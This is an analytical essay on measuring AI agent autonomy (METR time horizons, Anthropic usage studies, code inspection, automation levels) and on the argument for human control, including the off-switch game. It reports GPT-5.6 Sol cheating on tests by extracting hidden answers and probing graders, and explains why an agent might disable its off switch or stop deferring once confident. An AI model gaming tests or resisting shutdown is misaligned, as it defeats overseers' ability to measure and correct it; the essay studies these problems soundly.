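One possible reason is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord came to favour this view in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data by another researcher. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, the new curve has an extra parameter k:

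P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model again, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task. The estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6. For Opus 4.5, a k of 0.6 would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which would close most of the gap. A horizon of 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected an unusually low k for this model and was puzzled when the estimate was close to the others.

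But the same curve can arise with a failure rate that never changes within a task. Suppose Opus 4.5 always succeeds at half of the tasks, whatever their length, and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the other, harder half. At 27 minutes it succeeds at all of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, an average of 80%. At 289 minutes it still succeeds at all of the easy tasks but fails nearly all of the hard ones, an average of about 50%. These match its measured 80% and 50% horizons. The example is too simple to be true, because success would never fall below half, but including more kinds of task would smooth the curve.

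Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that it is general. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. The curve alone therefore can't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

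Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant within each task, passing a 30-minute task twice is as hard as passing a 60-minute task once. If the rate falls during a task, passing the shorter one twice should be harder. Zhao made this comparison in METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. Results for the five strongest models on the original suite suggested a rising rate. This result disappears on METR's newer suite when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on, and it could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics, which Zhao then checked.

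Experiments that follow an agent step by step are more direct. In those described in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answer without reasoning first, but a model that reasoned first stayed fairly stable over 100 turns.

The low 80% horizon may also come partly from how METR fits the curve. METR (2026) explains in a March note that a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon, which is the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

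Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, its horizons would be about 188 and 54 minutes, and the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 60 minutes. The choice of curve could then explain nearly the whole gap, though METR found that most models were less sensitive to it than Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. A small change in success rate can therefore change an 80% horizon in that range a lot, which is another reason to treat the 27 minutes as a rough estimate.

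Differences between tasks almost certainly play some part. According to METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every such task, it would succeed in six runs out of six on only one task in 64.

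If tasks differ this much, the shop's manager can learn which kinds of refund the agent gets right and let it handle only those without help. The manager couldn't do this if the agent had the same 50% chance of getting every refund right.

### Where the measurements stand

METR has changed both its task suite and its fitting method, so a horizon estimate is hard to interpret without its date. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many tasks that take people eight hours or longer as the previous version. This raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made every fitted curve too flat, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

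| Model | 50% horizon | Suite and date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | Original suite, December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1.1, January 2026, before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1.1, March 2026, after the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | 1.1, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 h | 1.1, June 2026 |
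| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out runs with cheating | 71 h | 1.1, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 h | 1.1, June 2026 |

Even after the correction, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, so the correction doesn't explain the gap between the two.

METR has only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because the suite has too few tasks hard enough to test it. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR has human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. It estimated the lengths of the rest, and its March note suggests that a typical estimate may be off by a factor of up to four. In a February progress report, METR (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models pass almost everything in it.

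METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

METR's standard practice is to count such runs as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

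The 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures for someone who wants to leave the model alone, because it counts a run as a failure if the model steals the answer instead of doing the job as asked. It may understate the model's capability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation came out on 26 June 2026. METR added no new models to its tracker between Mythos Preview in May and mid-August. The autumn papers by Zhao and by Nguyen and Fithian reanalyse METR's existing results without adding new models.

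### What a time horizon leaves out

A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them or how long agents run unattended in practice. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may work for less than eight hours.

A horizon measured on one kind of work also may not apply to another. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If the shop's agent had to click through the payment system instead of sending it tool calls, its horizon for refunds might be minutes even if its horizon for programming were hours.

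METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. "Clear the refund queue" has neither, since it doesn't mention postage or what to do about a disputed claim. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. Agents also struggled when they had to search for relevant information.

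Regular staff already know some of the missing information. When Kwa and colleagues tested real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. By that ratio, a task rated at eight hours might take an experienced maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. An employer who reads "eight hours" as a full day of an experienced employee's work would expect far too much of the agent.

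The scoring also doesn't account for the consequences of a failure. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, of which 16 involved abandoning the task too early and seven involved faulty reasoning. METR counts both kinds of failure equally. In the shop, an agent that gives up may leave a refund in the queue for someone else, while an agent that reasons badly may send £38 to the wrong customer. Two agents with the same horizon could therefore cost the shop very different amounts.

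METR's suite doesn't test whether an agent knows when to ask for help, because none of its tasks involve a conversation with a person. This is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. METR points out that it also makes very long horizons ambiguous. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do one without any feedback.

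Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at its 50% horizon. If it never asks for help, it gets 50 wrong. Now suppose it asks a person for help on 40 of the 50 tasks it would have failed and, unnecessarily, on 10 of the 50 it would have gotten right. It completes the other 50 alone and gets 10 wrong, a failure rate of 20%. Opus 4.5 would then be as reliable on the nearly five-hour tasks it completes alone as it is on 27-minute tasks when it never asks for help. What the model can do by itself would not have changed, and a person would have to answer 50 questions.

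A test of this ability would have to measure how often the agent asks when it needs to and how often it asks when it doesn't. An agent that asked about everything would make no mistakes on its own, but it would save nobody any work. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose would at least include a person to answer the agent's questions. But if an agent can't reliably tell when it needs help, like the agents Shapira and colleagues studied, the manager can't take a lack of questions as a sign that the refunds are correct.

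## Measuring how much independence people give agents

A time horizon is measured in tests where nobody helps the agent, so it can't show how often people step in or how long they let agents work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies real use, drawing on millions of interactions between people and agents that run on the company's Claude models.

Anthropic had two sources of data. It can follow sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, from beginning to end. In its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude, it sees individual tool calls and the text that led up to them, but can't reliably join them into sessions. The API data cover thousands of customers and many kinds of work, while Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

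Both sources are incomplete. If the shop's refund agent ran on Claude, Anthropic could see the tool call that refunds £38 for the boots, but not whether the manager checks the payments every evening. It might also be unable to tell a real payment from a test. The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions and gets results back. Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. The most detailed data therefore leave out many of the agents that people probably watch least.

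### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic measures the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A typical session has about four turns, so a turn that long might occur once in 250 sessions.

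The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Turn length is a rough measure of independence because it also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models generates text 2.5 times as fast. A 40-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 16 minutes in this mode, although the user would have no more control over it.

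Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, when they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined their length. It also notes that METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes.

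The conclusion may be right, but these figures don't support it very well. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because only METR's is in human time. If the agent worked five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its work would equal three and a half hours of human work. Users also have good reason not to leave an agent alone with tasks it fails half the time.

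Anthropic's records of its own staff fit a simpler explanation, that people step in less as the agent gets better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could happen whether or not the agent was able to work more independently than people let it.

### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

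By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 do it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, so their greater use of auto-approval may not mean they are paying less attention.

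Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. If the agent is about to delete the wrong file, a user who approves every action can reject the deletion without interrupting, while a user with auto-approval has to notice the mistake and stop the agent as it works. Giving the agent more freedom can therefore lead to more interruptions.

Interruptions can become more common per turn and rarer per action, so a higher rate per turn doesn't show that experienced users watch each action as closely as beginners do. In the June study, instructions from people whom Claude rated novices at the task led to about five actions each, while instructions from experts led to about twelve. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed in the same way, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users who interrupted 9% would interrupt once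 per 133. This is only an illustration, because knowing a subject isn't the same as having used Claude Code a lot.

People also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

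It's also unclear how much individuals change their habits. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start, and people who distrust the agent may stop using it before then.

In the API data, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

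Both percentages are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain the words of a person who isn't directing the agent. In the shop's case, Claude might count a customer's email asking for a refund as supervision.

### What agents ask for, and who decides

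Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and does this more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. It stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stops to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get passwords or other access (12%) and get approval (11%). These requests are direct evidence of human dependency because each one shows something the agent needs from a person.

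METR's tests don't include conversation with a person, so this information is new. But Anthropic counted Claude's questions without establishing whether Claude needed to ask them, or how often it should have asked and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that product features may affect the number.

The June study looked at who makes the decisions between stops, which counting stops doesn't show. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In Castelfranchi's terms, Claude Code has a lot of executive autonomy, while its users keep most of the control over goals.

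Agents also do more between instructions when users leave more of the decisions to them. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The time an agent spends waiting for people is another sign of dependence. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote an October statement by Anthropic that Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". An agent that asks few questions may still depend heavily on people, because it can stand idle for an hour waiting for a single answer.

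### Rating a million tool calls

Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from the public API for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a risk of 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their ratings.

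| What the tool calls did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Move metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Check that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

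The vast majority of calls were low-risk, and few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible.

Claude was rating its own behaviour or that of other Claude models. Anthropic compared the ratings with internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept its researchers from reading the underlying records. They also gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, so the ratings are better for comparing groups than for judging any single group. Even some of the comparisons look odd. Claude rated independent cryptocurrency trading as less risky than fixing a website, perhaps because it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest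 calls, including many that appear to steal data, were security tests.

The sample is made up of individual tool calls, and nearly half of them come from software engineering. An agent that edits files 500 times has 500 chances of appearing in the sample, while an agent that makes a single bank transfer has one. When the shop's agent refunds the boots, two of its five or so tool calls, the payment and the email to the customer, are hard or impossible to undo, but those two would be a tiny share of a sample that also included 500 file edits.

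### Reading the code

Usage data describe what agents did in the situations that came up, but one can also learn what an agent could do by reading its code before anyone runs it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. It scored each application on five features, each on a three-level scale. Two features concern the agent's possible impact, and three concern human oversight.

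| Feature | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No limit on interactions | 3 of 10 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 |
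| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 |

Many of these scores depend on a single setting. For instance, AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent asks for input after every step, and with "never" it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started.

Three researchers scored the applications. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 overall, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the code harder to assess.

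Inspecting an agent's code can reveal powers it hasn't used. Suppose the refund agent has never paid anyone more than £60, but its payment tool has no upper limit. It could pay someone £4,000 tomorrow. A person reading the code could notice the missing limit without running the agent and risking a bad payment.

Inspection can also show how much developers rely on default settings. Cihon and colleagues found that most applications kept AutoGen's defaults for human oversight. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default of running code in a protected container.

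However, code can't show whether the person in the loop is paying attention, how the model will behave, or how an agent adjusts to its user. Even the setting for human input can be misleading, because one agent may consult the user while others don't. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, had this arrangement, but the researchers gave Dream Team the highest autonomy score for this feature and GraphRAG the lowest.

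Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer might depend on which kinds of action require approval. In the shop, for example, approving a payment matters much more than approving the opening of an email.

### How much of the work an agent leads

Another approach is to judge how much of a job AI did and how much people did. The research organisation Epoch AI divides AI research and development into over sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each task on automation levels (AL) from 0 to 5. At AL0, AI is not involved, and AL1 and AL2 cover limited involvement. At AL3, labelled "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At AL4, labelled "AI leads", AI does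 most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, redirect it when needed and approve the results. At AL5, AI works without any person in the loop.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude leads puts at least 64% of the work at AL3, where people still direct it closely.

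Claude "leads" 26% of the work in the sense that it has a lot of executive autonomy on tasks people have given it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that a person supplies the request and supervises, though its headline suggests that Claude is in charge.

Anthropic produced the figure itself by examining internal records such as Slack messages. Outsiders may be able to check such figures in future. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its employees.

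Even if the ratings are accurate, the increase from under 1% to 26% may make the change look more sudden than it was, because AL4 is a threshold. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many AL3 tasks, a small improvement could have moved all of them to AL4 within a few months.

A single percentage also doesn't show how AI-led work is distributed. If a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks, it might lead two or three tasks in every project, or every task in two projects and six in a third. Pistillo and colleagues worry about the second case, because nobody outside the company would know that people were only supervising whole lines of research. They recommend that companies report levels for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

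Pistillo and colleagues were still citing the 26% in November 2026, and no other company they discuss has published a comparable number. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at tasks from the same list, but not their automation levels. It also reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures the volume of agent work, which can be high even when people direct the agents closely.

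METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic between August and October 2026 offers some outside evidence. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up in October to AI, mainly AI that helps researchers. It judged that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with Anthropic's report that nothing had reached AL5, although Pistillo and colleagues point out that the published assessment omits most of the decisive evidence.

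### Why the measures can disagree

An agent's turns can get longer while people intervene less, its code stays the same and its share of the work rises. Each measure is affected by things that don't affect the others. Suppose the manager approves every payment the refund agent makes, and each request for approval ends a turn. The table shows how the measures would probably change if one thing changed at a time.

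| Change | Turn length | Interventions per turn | Autonomy score from the code | Share of work the agent leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop switches to a faster model | Shorter | Same | Same | Same |
| The shop removes the approval step | Longer | More | Higher | Same or higher |
| The manager stops watching | Same or longer | Fewer | Same | Same |
| The agent starts asking about doubtful claims | Shorter | Fewer | Same | Same or lower |

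A faster model shortens the agent's turns, so the agent looks less independent by turn length even though the manager is no more involved. Removing the approval step gives the agent more freedom, but the manager may have to interrupt more often because they can no longer refuse a payment before it is made.

The number of interventions is the hardest measure to interpret. It falls if the manager stops watching, which leaves the agent more independent, but it also falls if the agent starts bringing its doubtful claims to the manager, which makes the agent less independent. The shop could distinguish between these cases by also counting the agent's questions.

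## The argument that more autonomy needs more control

Suppose every measure showed the refund agent working with less help from the shop's staff. Many people would conclude that the shop now needs more control measures, meaning ways for people to limit, watch, correct or stop a system. The argument for this has five premises.

1. Each human step that a developer removes was also a place where somebody could catch an error.
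2. Errors accumulate over the steps of a task.
3. An agent's actions have effects, while an output that is waiting for a human decision has none yet.
4. Instructions are incomplete, so the agent has to fill the gaps.
5. Some subgoals, such as keeping access or avoiding shutdown, serve almost any goal, so an agent may pursue them whatever its instructions are.

The first four apply even to an agent that does its best to follow instructions. The fifth is about agents that might resist correction and is much more controversial.

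### Human steps as checks

A staff member who pastes a customer's email into the shop's chatbot to get a reply may also notice that this is the customer's third email this week, or that the name on it doesn't match the order. The pasting therefore serves as a check, though nobody designed it as one. If the shop connects the chatbot directly to the mailbox, it loses that check, and nobody thinks to replace it because it was never listed as a safeguard.

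However, many human checks catch no errors. A check only works if the person has the information, time and power to act on it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about how people can halt AI agents, cites a study by Green of 41 policies on human oversight. Green concluded that the policies make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a human check that people can't actually perform. Frontline staff then take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Removing a check like this does not reduce safety.

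This objection limits the premise but doesn't refute it. Before removing a human step, a developer needs to find out which problems it caught. In the shop, ordinary software could flag repeated emails and names that don't match, so a person wouldn't need to perform the check, though it would still be necessary.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a job takes an agent 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error makes the job fail. The chance that the job succeeds is 0.99^100, or 37%. If a person corrects 90% of the errors, only one step in a thousand has an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or 90%.

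Both figures assume that errors are independent, so that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. In practice, errors often share a cause. If the agent never makes a mistake on half of its jobs and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, its average is still 99% per step, but it completes (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or 57%, of its jobs without an error. One error can also lead to others, as when the agent misreads an order number and then looks up the wrong parcel and emails the wrong customer. If the agent is 99% reliable until its first error, these later errors don't lower the 37%, because the job has already gone wrong, but they leave more to repair.

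The best objection to the second premise is that agents can correct themselves. If the payment system rejects an order number, the agent can look it up again. The table, which still assumes independence, shows how much self-correction might matter.

| Share of its own errors the agent repairs | All 100 steps right, no person | All 100 steps right, person repairs 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
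| Half | 61% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its own errors does as well alone as an agent that repairs none does with a person watching. Adding a person to the self-repairing agent raises its success rate by nine percentage points, compared with 53 for the agent that repairs none. The person may add even less, because the errors the agent misses are probably also the hardest for a person to spot. A convincing forgery of a courier's page, for example, might fool both. If the person catches only half of what the agent misses, the success rate with a person watching falls from 99% to 95%.

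Errors accumulate at a rate that depends on the agent, and a human check helps less as the agent gets better at correcting itself. A person doesn't have to check every step. Someone who looks only at finished jobs, and finds and repairs 90% of the spoiled ones, raises the share of successful jobs to 37% + 0.9 × 63%, or 94%. That is slightly better than checking all 100 steps, and takes much less work, but it works only if the person can still undo the damage after the job is finished.

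### Acting on incomplete instructions

A member of staff can delete the chatbot's draft but can't easily recall the agent's payment. The agent may also work much faster than anyone can check. If it misreads the refund policy and the manager only looks at its work after all 41 messages, the shop could already have lost £1,558, at £38 each. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, may not work well on agents, and that harm from irreversible actions may be impossible to undo.

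One objection to the third premise is that outputs have effects too. Hurried staff may send the chatbot's draft without reading it, and a customer who gets bad advice may act on it. Another is that many actions are easy to undo. Both objections are correct, and they show that the line between outputs and actions is in the wrong place. It should instead separate cases where someone has a real chance to intervene before the harm becomes permanent from cases where no one does. Nobody has that chance when a draft is sent unread, but someone does when a bank holds a payment for a day. Still, neglect is more dangerous with the agent, because its actions take effect unless someone stops them, while the chatbot's drafts have no effect until someone uses them.

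The fourth premise is that instructions such as "clear the refund queue" leave gaps. Longer instructions help, but nobody can list every case in advance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this to the problem of incomplete contracts in economics. An employee may want something different from the employer, but an artificial agent need not have interests of its own, so the problem arises because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation.

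Reactive systems have the same problem, as the fixed rule did with furniture, but they fail differently. Customers whose claims the rule rejected presumably complained. An agent would guess, and if it guessed too generously, few of the customers it overpaid would report it.

A better objection is that filling gaps in instructions is a skill, and capable agents may be good at it, just as experienced employees can work without a rule for every case. This is a good reason to expect better agents to make fewer bad guesses. But the shop can only learn how well an agent guesses from the gaps that agent has already met, and the shop will give a more capable agent larger jobs with more gaps.

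### Subgoals that serve many goals

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager will switch the agent off halfway through the queue, leaving about 20 messages unanswered. An agent that planned only to maximise the number of answered messages would expect to answer two more (0.1 × 20) if it disabled the off switch. It would also have a reason to disable the switch if its goal were to sell shoes or write poems, because it can't do either once it is off. Money, computing power and access to the payment system are similarly useful for many different goals.

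Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this idea to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be a subgoal for most artificial agents. In Stuart Russell's version, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The agent in the example has no wish to survive and only counts messages, so people miss the point when they reply that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself.

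But the premise holds only if the agent predicts that people might stop it, has some means of preventing this, and treats its goal as settled. Developers can sometimes remove the means. Holtman (2019) notes that this is often easy in limited systems such as self-driving cars, where it is enough to install a physical off switch and make sure the car has no moving parts that can damage the switch or keep people away from it. It is harder with an agent that can run any program on the computer that hosts it.

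Developers might also prevent the agent from treating its goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent pursuing almost any goal, but accepts, based on a simple game, that this does not hold for an agent with well-founded uncertainty about what its goal should be.

### The off-switch game

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, an agent considering an action has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by telling a person what it intends to do and letting that person either allow the action or switch the agent off.

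Let u be how good the action would be for the person, where switching the agent off has a value of 0. The agent aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows u. If the agent acts without deferring, the expected result is E[u], the average of the possible values of u weighted by their probabilities. If it defers, a rational person allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. The result is then the larger of u and 0, with an expected value of E[max(u, 0)].

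Suppose the refund agent has learned of a courier strike and is considering refunding everyone with a late parcel, including customers who haven't asked. It assigns a 60% chance to the manager being pleased (u = +10) and a 40% chance to the manager being horrified (u = −10).

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent should defer. This holds for any numbers, because max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, so its average can't be less than E[u] or 0. If the agent thinks u could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. An agent like this has a reason to keep its off switch working, since the manager only uses the switch to prevent something the agent would also want to prevent.

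The result holds only if the manager's decision carries information about u. If the manager allowed or stopped the action by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the agent would do better to act.

Between these extremes, suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the value of u. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

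At e = 0.4 this is 2, the same as acting, so deferring has no advantage if the manager is wrong at least 40% of the time. This threshold equals the agent's own chance of being wrong. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the agent thinks the action is probably good, it should defer only to a manager who is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 95% sure would defer only to a manager who is wrong less than 5% of the time. An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect manager, and loses something if the manager ever makes a mistake.

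Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

They model human error as happening mostly when little is at stake, which is more optimistic than a flat error rate. With one plausible setting, a person would be wrong 45% of the time about an action worth 1 or −1, but only 12% of the time about an action worth 10 or −10. That seems right for a manager who sees which decisions are important, but less so for one clicking through 41 requests that all look alike.

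Designers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows nothing about what the manager wants can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, agents were most useful when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making them more uncertain than that increased their incentive to defer but made them less useful, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

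### Criticisms of the off-switch game

The model assumes that asking the manager doesn't reduce the payoff. If the manager's time and the delay together reduce it by more than 4 in the example, deferring is worth less than the 2 the agent gets by acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results hold only if getting feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

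Garber and colleagues instead drop the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
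|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which loses at most 1, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. The person can safely make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it knows, but Garber and colleagues prove that in some cases it is optimal for the assistant to defer less when the person is better informed.

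This is a realistic problem for the shop, where the agent has the information on the courier's page and the manager knows what the owner will tolerate. It is less alarming than an agent that resists shutdown, because here the agent is right to act. But the manager can't tell whether an agent had a good reason to act without asking.

Another criticism is that the agent may stop deferring as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Updated deference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that an agent uncertain about our preferences has a reason to study us, and that once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer.

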